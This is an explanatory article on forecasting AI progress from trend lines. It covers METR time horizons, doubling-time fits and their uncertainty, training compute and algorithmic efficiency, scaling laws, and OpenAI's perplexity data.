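# Forecasting AI progress from trend lines in model capability, interface design and compute

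## What a trend-line forecast of AI is

A trend-line forecast predicts a quantity from its past values. The forecaster measures the quantity at several dates, fits a curve, called the trend line, to the measurements, and extends it to future dates. People used the method long before they applied it to artificial intelligence, with mixed results. The computing power of chips doubled roughly every two years for five decades, a pattern known as Moore's law, and anyone who extended that line did well. Passenger aircraft also became faster year after year from 1930 to 1960, but their speed then levelled off at about 500 knots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science for policymakers, lists both cases among the historical parallels for where AI might go by 2030.

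Two research organisations do much of the measuring in AI. Epoch AI records the computing power that goes into AI models and their test results, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests how long a task AI systems can finish. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, treats extrapolating trends as one of four main ways to forecast AI. In *Straight lines on graphs*, a METR researcher who blogs as joelbkr describes how most people start out suspicious of trend lines, make their own guesses, and then notice that the lines were more accurate. This account doesn't test the method, but it partly explains why so many people who watch AI closely have come to trust it.

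### Exponential growth and doubling time

Most trend lines in AI describe exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. For example, a quantity that starts at 10 and quadruples each year reaches 40 after one year and 160 after two.

| Year | Value | Rise on the year before | Logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | | 1.00 |
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 1.60 |
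| 2 | 160 | 120 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 640 | 480 | 2.81 |

On an ordinary chart, these points stay near the bottom and then rise steeply, because each year's increase is much larger than the last. A logarithmic scale puts equal multiplications at equal distances, so the step from 10 to 100 is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000. On that scale the four points lie on a straight line, because their logarithm goes up by 0.60 every year. This is why people who study explosive growth talk about "straight lines".

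The doubling time of an exponentially growing quantity is how long it takes to double. The quantity in the example quadruples each year, which is two doublings, so its doubling time is six months. For a quantity that grows by a factor *g* each year, the doubling time in months is 12 × log 2 ÷ log *g*. Extending the example by two years, to year 5, adds four doublings and gives 10,240. Extending a straight line through the last two points on a chart with a linear scale would give 1,600.

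*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) applies the same method to leading AI models trained between September 2010 and August 2024. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of the number of arithmetic operations used to train each model, with dates measured in days. Dividing the logarithm of 2 by the slope gives a doubling time of 5.3 months (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 5.5), or growth of about 4.8 times a year.

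### Compute, capability and interfaces

AI forecasters draw trend lines through three different things: model capability, interface design and compute. Compute, short for computational resources, is the easiest to define. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. The largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers do not always publish the figure, so outsiders often have to estimate it, but the quantity they are estimating has a definite value.

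Capability, meaning what a system can do, has no such unit. Researchers usually compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One well-known benchmark, MMLU, scores a model by the share of exam questions it answers correctly in subjects from chemistry to law. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts such tests with rulers and scales because they measure abstract constructs only indirectly. The contrast is fair, but units of length also rest on convention. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that the metre began as an agreed fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, calculated using an assumption about how flat the Earth is. Still, two metres is twice as long as one, whereas a model that scores 80% on a benchmark cannot be said to be twice as capable as one that scores 40%.

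One remedy is to tie a model's ability to an outside scale that people already understand. METR's time horizon uses hours of skilled human work. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) calls this general approach "capability anchoring" and sets conditions for it, including that the outside scale must predict which tasks are hard for a model. If human working time did not track difficulty for the model, an estimate in hours would be wrong even though it was easy to understand.

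Capability trends usually follow frontier models, but definitions of "frontier" differ. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists capability relative to other models, capability combined with danger to public safety, and a legal threshold of training compute, along with the view that the term is hype. The relative definition suits trend lines best, because a fixed threshold would include more and more models that had long since fallen behind. Under this definition, a frontier model is one that was among the most capable in existence when its developer released it.

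Many of the systems that researchers now test are agents, which are models that take a series of actions with software tools to finish a task. The software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions is called a harness, or scaffold. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as a model plus a harness, a formula that became popular early in 2026. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) compares the model to an engine and the harness to the rest of the vehicle. The harness includes a list of available tools, a component that trims the history to what matters, a check on whether the work was done, and a loop in which the model reasons, acts and looks at the result. An agent's score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and a trend line through agents' scores mixes progress in the two.

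An interface is the means by which a person gives a system work, follows its progress and corrects it. It differs from a harness, which connects the model to its tools. Examples of interfaces include a chat window, suggestions that appear while a programmer types, and a screen where someone hands over a job and returns later to inspect the result. Forecasters can date these designs, but they have no agreed unit for measuring the distance between them or comparing the size of one step with the next. Instead, they count things such as the number of users or how long people leave a system working before they step in, and have to guess the design from how it is used.

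### The five steps and where each can fail

Every trend-line forecast goes through five steps, whether or not the forecaster spells them out:

1. Choose a quantity.
2. Collect points.
3. Choose a curve.
4. Extend it.
5. Translate the result into a claim about the world.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has all five. The quantity is a single capability score for each model, estimated from results on many benchmarks. The points are the scores of successive models, and the curve is a straight line that rises by 0.55 units a year. Three more years at that rate would add 1.65 units and bring the score to around 4.4 by October 2028. These units are hard to interpret, so the researchers also express the trend as a time horizon, which corresponds roughly to a doubling every five months. They call the extrapolation naive, since it leaves out whatever drives the trend.

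Careful fitting cannot rescue a forecast that tracks the wrong quantity. The quantity that is easy to count may not be the one that matters, as when someone reads a compute trend as a trend in ability. A benchmark may also measure something vague. *The Benchmark Trap* cites a review of 445 language model benchmarks, more than half of which used a contested definition of what they tested or no definition at all. Forecasters in other fields report similar difficulty. *The basic steps in a forecasting task*, from Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's general forecasting textbook on OTexts, describes defining the problem as often the hardest part.

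A trend line can mislead if it has few data points or if the way they were produced skews them. The METR trend appears to steepen around 2024, which many people attribute to new training methods. joelbkr is sceptical, and suggests that the tasks that now distinguish models have come to resemble the tasks companies train them on, so the line describes an increasingly narrow range of work. joelbkr also allows that the steepening may be luck, because the chart has only about 20 effective data points.

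The same points can support different curves. *Think Fast* (2026) measured the time horizons of models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning. A straight line on a linear scale explained 46% of the variation, an exponential 87% and a hyperbola 82%. The exponential and the hyperbola fit the past similarly well but give very different forecasts, because a hyperbola reaches infinity at a definite date. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) argues instead for an S-shaped curve, which flattens unless another breakthrough arrives. The choice among such curves depends on a belief about what produces the growth as well as on the fit.

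Extending a trend line is mechanical, which makes it look safer than it is. Small differences in the growth rate compound. Sarma and colleagues estimate that frontier training compute grows fourfold to sixfold a year; over five years, the lower rate gives a thousandfold increase and the upper rate nearly 7,800-fold. The starting date matters as much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two figures for how much training compute could grow by 2030, 125-fold in one place and roughly 3,000-fold in another. Growth of fivefold a year gives the smaller figure after three years and the larger after five. The forecast also assumes that whatever produced the past trend will continue, and the line itself contains no evidence for that.

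Most readers encounter a trend-line forecast after its number has been translated into a claim about the world. Arguments over who was right usually start there, because two people can attach different claims to the same number. A model that scores 90% on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build working software, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns, and a successful demonstration may be some way from being a product. Sarma and colleagues separate three events that forecasters tend to conflate: a capability exists somewhere, often only inside the company that developed it; people use it widely; and its effects show up in productivity, jobs or security. The time between these events varies widely. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within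 two months of its launch. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right.

### Expert judgement and first principles

The obvious alternative to extrapolating a trend line is to ask experts. They can consider evidence that is not in any chart, such as a promising result that has not yet affected any score, and CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook, recommends their judgement for questions with little data. But their answers depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, summarised by Sarma and colleagues, the median date for an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, it was 2116. A forecaster can refit a trend line with a different curve to see how the forecast changes, but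 cannot test an expert's judgement this way. The two methods are also not independent, because experts look at the charts too.

A different approach starts from how hard a task is in principle. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) contrasts this "first principles" reasoning with extrapolation from what AI can already do. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, granted that extrapolation is often the more reliable guide to the rate of progress on tasks that AI already performs at some minimal level. He argued that it is much worse for tasks that AI cannot do at all, where it leads people to underestimate what is coming. His estimate starts from the human brain, which he takes to perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person lives about a billion seconds by the age of 30, so a lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, which frontier training runs had already passed. He concluded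 that computers had the power and, for most tasks, the data, but lacked a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

Erdil estimated how much compute it would take to find an algorithm for human-level AI. He set the upper limit at 10⁴⁵ FLOP, a bound on the computation that evolution could have used, and the lower limit at what people had used so far, between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP. He treated each factor of ten between these limits as equally likely to contain the amount needed. If cumulative compute grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of at least fifteen factors, which gives a chance of about 20%. He halved that to allow for errors in the model and arrived at 10% for human-level AI by 2030, but added that the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

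The main weakness is the assumption of an even spread across factors of ten, which largely determines the result but isn't based on any measurement. Estimates of the brain's computing power also vary by orders of magnitude, as Sarma and colleagues note. The thousandfold growth by 2030 is itself extrapolated from a trend, so the two methods are less separate than Erdil's contrast suggests.

Erdil's examples of failed extrapolation also come from people who assumed that future AI would resemble the AI of their day, not from people who extended a line through measurements. In an influential 2013 economics paper on which jobs computers could take over, Frey and Osborne tied automation to tasks for which a programmer could write explicit rules, and deep learning overturned that within a decade. Later writers described AI as cheap prediction, shortly before systems that generate text and images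 took over. Erdil's criticism still applies to trend lines when the forecaster chooses what to measure, because nobody plots an ability that no system has. He reprints a 2016 table of what AI could do that has no entry for programming, mathematics or answering questions. In March 2025 he observed that remote work and robotics lacked good benchmarks, and that even with them, a straight line through scores near zero might put success decades or even centuries away.

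## How a trend is fitted and how uncertain the result is

### The log-linear fit

Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of past measurements is called a log-linear fit. METR's time horizon, the length of task in skilled-human working time that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, makes a convenient example. The forecaster takes each model's horizon *h* and release date *t*, computes the natural logarithm of *h*, and finds the straight line

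ln *h* = *a* + *b* *t*

that passes closest to the points. Here *a* sets the height of the line and *b* is its slope, the amount by which ln *h* rises per day or per year. "Closest" normally means least squares: the chosen line has the smallest possible sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Because these are distances between logarithms, a model at double the line's value is exactly as far from it as a model at half.

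A horizon doubles whenever its logarithm rises by ln 2, about 0.693, so

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ *b*.

Suppose three models come out a year apart, with horizons of 10, 30 and 40 minutes. Their natural logarithms are 2.30, 3.40 and 3.69. With three evenly spaced points, the least-squares slope is the last logarithm minus the first, divided by two, which gives 0.69 a year and a doubling time of one year. The line also passes through the average of the points, so its values for the three models are 11.4, 22.9 and 45.8 minutes. Three years after the newest model, the line reaches 366 minutes, about six hours. Applying the same doubling time to the newest model's 40 minutes instead gives 320 minutes. Forecasters use both methods, and the results differ more when the newest model is far from the line.

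*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, fitted such a line to 12 frontier models released between 2019 and 2025. The horizons ran from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, both OpenAI models. The slope gave a doubling time of 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240), or growth of about 3.4 times a year. The line accounted for at least 96% of the variation in ln *h*. A model can still miss the line by a factor of two and barely change that percentage, because the horizons differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

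### Why forecasters keep only the record-setters

Many forecasters fit the line only to models that scored higher than every earlier model, because they usually want to know what the best available system will be able to do. If small, cheap models counted too, a year with many of them would flatten the line even if the best models kept improving at the same pace. When METR enlarged its set of test tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because models far from the frontier at release were unlikely to change the trend.

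The rule also biases the records upward, because it keeps lucky scores and discards unlucky ones. A slightly better model that happens to score low is left off the chart. If it happens to score high, it becomes the record, and the next model has to beat an inflated score. Constant inflation would raise the whole line without changing its slope, but this inflation grows with the number of competing models. If measurement errors are independent and normally distributed, the best score among two equally capable models is on average 0.56 standard deviations too high, and the best among five is 1.16 too high. Luck therefore makes the slope of the records too steep as developers release more models each year. The effect on METR's chart is probably smaller, since every model attempts the same tasks and much of the error is common to all of them.

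A record also covers only the models that somebody tested. METR publishes new measurements on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warns there against treating the page as a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026 the page had no figure for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

Including companies' unreleased models can also change the estimated trend. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks, had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic had earlier reported 1.7 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, METR attributed the difference to newer, unreleased models in its data.

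### Where the line starts

The slope is an average over the period the forecaster chooses. METR's January 2026 release gives doubling times for the same measure from three starting dates, and the longest doubling time is more than twice the shortest.

This affects a forecast of when models will reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. METR (2026) estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 11 hours and 59 minutes. A working month is about 13.9 times as long, which is 3.8 doublings away (2^3.8 ≈ 13.9).

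| Models included | Doubling time | Time for 3.8 doublings | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | about 2 years | early 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | about 16 months | June 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | about 11 months | January 2027 |

The doubling times in the table don't include a correction METR made to its statistical model on 3 March 2026, though the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 does. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. Its effect on the doubling times should be modest, with the shortest lengthening by roughly 5%, because a 20% cut at the end of the line removes about a third of a doubling and a line from early 2024 to late 2025 spans about seven doublings.

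The 13 months between the earliest and latest dates in the table come entirely from the choice of starting year. For the line since 2023, METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time, which means 13 to 20 months to reach a one-month horizon. That seven-month range is about half the spread caused by the choice of starting year. Uncertainty about the newest model has a smaller effect. When METR left out publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, which would delay the one-month horizon by two months at the fastest rate and five at the slowest.

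Kwa and colleagues use an earlier model, OpenAI's o1, to show why an error in the doubling time can change a forecast more than an error in the model's current horizon. Its horizon was 39 minutes, eight doublings short of one working month, so at 218 days per doubling, models would reach a one-month horizon in 4.8 years. The forecast would be 0.6 years longer if o1's true horizon were half as long, and 4.8 years longer if the doubling time were twice as long.

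Fitting a trend over a longer period uses more data points, so noise averages out more. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their line for 2024 and 2025 because it was fitted to seven frontier models. They had already found that models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of about three months, a result too fragile to extrapolate. They wrote very short tasks so that they could measure GPT-2 and GPT-3 and extend the series back to 2019.

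A short window makes sense if something changed, such as the new training methods that many people credit with steepening the METR trend around 2024. Kwa and colleagues say these may have brought only a one-time gain. Starting the line at a visible bend can also mislead, because people notice bends where a low point happens to precede a run of high ones. Kwa and colleagues recommend testing whether the change in slope is larger than chance would produce.

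The scale may also explain some of the steepness. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Frontier models crossed this easier range between GPT-4, with a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 60 minutes. Trend lines that start in 2023 or 2024 include this range, so they may overstate how quickly models will get through the harder tasks beyond it.

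Whichever rate is right, METR cannot yet confirm a one-month horizon. Since May 2026 it has said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Errors that accumulate

A log-linear fit treats each departure from the line as temporary. If one model comes out well above the line, the forecast for the next is still a point on the line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, argue that technologies do not behave this way. They studied unit costs, and they describe the logarithm of a cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

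*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ.

Each year the logarithm changes by a constant drift μ plus a random shock *n*. Shocks persist because each year's change is added to the previous year's value.

To forecast τ steps ahead, they start from the latest value and add τ times the estimated drift. Their estimate of the drift is the average of the last *m* steps, which is simply the latest value minus the value *m* steps earlier, divided by *m*. The forecast can then go wrong in two ways. New shocks arrive, and if each has variance *K*², then τ of them add up to τ*K*². The drift estimate is also off, because it averages only *m* past shocks. Its variance is *K*²/*m*, and since the forecast multiplies the drift by τ, this contributes τ²*K*²/*m*. Together,

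variance of the error = *K*² (τ + τ²/*m*).

With six years of data, the two parts grow like this, in units of *K*²:

| Years ahead (τ) | From new shocks | From the drift estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 12 | 12 | 24 | 36 |

When τ equals *m*, the total is 2*m*, compared with *m* for a forecaster who knew the true drift. Forecasting as far ahead as the data reach back therefore doubles the variance, which makes the typical error about 1.4 times as large. Beyond that point, most of the variance comes from not knowing the slope. The forecaster also has to estimate *K* from the same few steps, which multiplies the expected ratio of the squared error to the estimated *K*² by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), or 1.67 for six steps.

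Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data up to a past date and comparing the forecast with what happened. They did this 6,391 times for 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, using five past steps and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with forecast distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Years of faster and slower progress tend to come in runs, and once the formula included one extra parameter for this, the predicted errors matched the observed ones.

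They also tried longer windows, from 4 steps to 16, and the errors shrank as the window grew. This is the best evidence here for starting a line as early as the data allow, though it comes from technologies whose rates of improvement were fairly stable. The researchers acknowledge that trends sometimes break, but they found the breaks too small and too rare to ruin the forecasts.

The test makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The researchers dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because they had not clearly improved over the full record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time would not have known which ones to drop. The remaining technologies also all improved more slowly than AI time horizons. The fastest, DNA sequencing, took about ten months per doubling, and technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks.

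Knowing more about the cause of a trend may not improve forecasts much. Costs tend to fall as factories make more of something, but *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts based on cumulative production were only slightly better than forecasts based on time alone. In most cases, the two missed in the same direction by a similar amount.

### What the published interval leaves out

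Three separate things can make a trend-line forecast wrong: noise in each point, an error in the slope, and the wrong choice of curve.

Estimates of individual models' horizons are very uncertain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. Much of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and a set that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's horizon together. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope than in any single horizon because an error shared by all the models moves the line up or down without tilting it. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, supports this. It found that allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks could move individual horizons by more than a factor of two, but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in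 every variation. A bias that grows with task difficulty could have a larger effect on the doubling time, for example if METR hired stronger people to time the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

Errors that differ between old and new models change the slope of the fitted line. METR's January 2026 update lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, just inside METR's earlier interval of 129 to 211 days.

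The way researchers compute intervals usually leaves out the chance that the curve is wrong. Kwa and colleagues used a bootstrap, in which they drew new random samples from their tasks and attempts 10,000 times, fitted a line to each, and reported the range of slopes. Every line was straight on a logarithmic scale, so none could level off or speed up, and the interval describes only how uncertain the slope is if growth really is exponential.

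Including other curves would require a probability for each, which the data do little to determine. Kwa and colleagues considered a curve that levels off and one that accelerates, but the early part of the first looks like an exponential, and the second can match one exactly. With only 12 models, they thought extra parameters would mostly fit noise. METR notes that small changes in the data can move the levelling-off curve's ceiling enormously when growth has not yet slowed. Researchers therefore tend to report the interval for one curve and discuss the others in words.

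Kwa and colleagues gave an 80% interval about two years wide, centred on mid-2029, for when AI reaches the one-month horizon. They noted that this interval leaves out most of their uncertainty, which comes from possible future changes to the trend and from whether the results carry over to real work. In a January 2026 note (METR, 2026), one of the paper's main authors complained that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

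The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration for Anthropic, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae, METR judged that the true speed-up on well-defined tasks could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, which is wider than the statistical interval. METR also warned that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster than it was.

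Hindcasting can cover all three sources of error at once. Farmer and Lafond measured how far past forecasts missed, so their result already includes any trend that broke in their data. AI time horizons still provide few old forecasts to check, because the series begins in 2019, and those forecasts all come from a single technology.

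## Compute trends and what they say about capability

Training compute has a much longer record than time horizons. Epoch AI's dataset of milestone models begins in 1952 and measures compute in the same unit throughout. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval of fourfold to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. The largest training run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

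### Spending, price and time

A developer can use more FLOP by spending more or by getting more FLOP per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training grows 3.5-fold a year and that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. The product of these rates is 5.2, close to the measured fivefold annual growth in FLOP, although the two estimates cover different periods. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth.

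The price of compute falls unevenly. Performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell, a newer generation of Nvidia chips. A forecaster who fitted a line to the flat period would have missed the jump.

Training compute equals the number of chips times the speed of each chip times the length of the run. Longer runs cost more, so the spending figure already includes their effect. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and attributes about a third of all scaling since 2018 to longer training. This cannot go on for long, because a developer who starts a run commits to the methods available then, while better ones keep appearing. Epoch AI estimates that it is better to wait than to start a run that would take more than about 8.6 months (interval 6.1 to 14.2). On current trends,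 runs reach that length around May 2027, though the date could fall anywhere from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped lengthening and nothing else changed, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Developers also improve algorithmic efficiency, the capability they get from a given amount of compute. Researchers measure its growth by how much the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls each year. If a score that took 10²⁵ FLOP last year takes 10²⁴ now, efficiency has risen tenfold. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a chosen base year. If efficiency rises tenfold each year, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP two years after the base year has an effective compute of 10²⁸ FLOP.

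Nobody knows the rate of these gains well. A 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, which many forecasters use, put it at about threefold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from February 2026, the best guess is tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. With training compute growing fivefold a year, the guesses lead to very different places:

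| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute after one year | After three years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (bottom of Epoch AI's interval) | 10× | 1,000× | 3.6 months |
| 3× (Ho and colleagues) | 15× | 3,375× | 3.1 months |
| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess) | 50× | 125,000× | 2.1 months |
| 50× (top of the interval) | 250× | about 16 million× | 1.5 months |

Almost all of that spread comes from efficiency. Over three years, compute growth of fourfold to sixfold a year gives a factor of 64 to 216, while efficiency gains give a factor of 8 to 125,000.

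The calculation in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* shows why the range is so wide. It relates a model's capability score *C* to its training compute *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*.

Here *k* is how much the score rises with compute when the methods stay the same, and *b* reflects the quality of the methods. The researchers estimated *k* at 0.168 on average by comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year. Small changes in *k* change this estimate a lot because *k* is in the denominator of the exponent. Using only the second Llama generation gives a fourfold reduction a year, while using only the third gives a twentyfold reduction.

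The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an even higher estimate, 16-fold to 60-fold a year. It tracks the models that reached a given capability level with the least compute to date, and these are usually catching up with existing models. Developers who are catching up can train on a stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI cites an early case in which distillation preserved 97% of a model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Developers at the frontier have no stronger model to distill, so the higher figure is a poor guide to progress there.

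Multiplying the two trends is also questionable because efficiency gains may depend on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶, and extending the curves to 10²³ gives more than 20,000-fold. This one change of design accounts for 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute. If that is right, much of the apparent progress from new ideas came from using a few old ideas at larger scale, and efficiency gains would slow if compute growth did. The evidence is thin because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the result extends them by a factor of 100,000. Epoch AI's post attributes at least as much of the gains to better training data, partly because models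 kept improving during 2025 without much growth in training compute.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Until 2025, OpenAI used about 100 times as much training compute for each numbered generation of GPT as for the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which came out that February. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a shift in emphasis from pre-training to post-training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. In post-training, developers shape the model for particular uses, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever led to success.

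Most developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use far more post-training compute productively, and tripling it became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. It was also much cheaper, because post-training used so little compute to begin with. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million and $2 million would give the same performance.

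OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but experiments on large models are slow and expensive, good training problems take time to design, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. OpenAI also had a limited supply of chips. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that it had about 500,000 GPUs, the processors used for AI, at the start of 2025. Continuing the old pattern would have meant a pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which he estimates would have needed at least 200,000 GPUs. That would probably have occupied about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, while customers' requests were already using an estimated 44% of its compute.

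A shift from pre-training to post-training distorts the trend line for training compute. If a run uses 100 units of compute for pre-training and 1 for post-training, three successive tenfold increases in post-training raise the total from 101 to 110, then 200, then 1,100. The first increase may improve the model a great deal while raising total compute by only 9%. After the third, post-training uses most of the compute, and further progress by this route requires as much compute as progress through pre-training did. Epoch AI therefore expected training compute to return to its earlier growth with GPT-6.

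The most capable models are often not the ones that use the most compute. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, while the training compute of the most compute-intensive models grew fivefold a year. A final training run is also only part of a company's research and development compute. OpenAI's spending on that compute probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even as its flagship's final run shrank. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* notes that most of the 2024 compute went to experiments.

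Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer, for example by having it write out its reasoning before it replies. Training compute does not include this extra computation, so a forecaster who plots capability against training FLOP will wrongly attribute the resulting gains to training. Those gains may stop when users will no longer pay for the extra time.

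### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute. The best known comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind:

*L* = *E* + *A* *N*^(−α) + *B* *D*^(−β).

*L* is the error in predicting text. *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and *D* is the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model trains on. *A* and *B* are constants, and *E* is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became.

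With α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28, ten times the parameters shrinks the second term to 46% of its size, and ten times the data shrinks the third to 52%. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to *N* × *D*, so making both changes takes 100 times the compute and cuts the error above *E* by about half. If compute grows fivefold a year, that increase takes nearly three years. The curve is smooth and has held over a wide range of sizes, which makes it a good basis for forecasting error. But the formula doesn't predict what a model with a given error can do.

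### Perplexity as a trend line

OpenAI published data on this in November 2026. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported how well successive models predicted text they had not trained on, in this case OpenAI's internal code. The measure is log-perplexity. For each token, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and log-perplexity is the average of minus the logarithm of those probabilities. Lower is better. Assuming natural logarithms, the figures convert back into a typical (geometric average) probability for the correct token:

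| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | at least 45% | major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A later internal upgrade | about 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |

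Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. He proposes that companies agree on limits, set partly by perplexity, and not cross them until they can monitor their models better.

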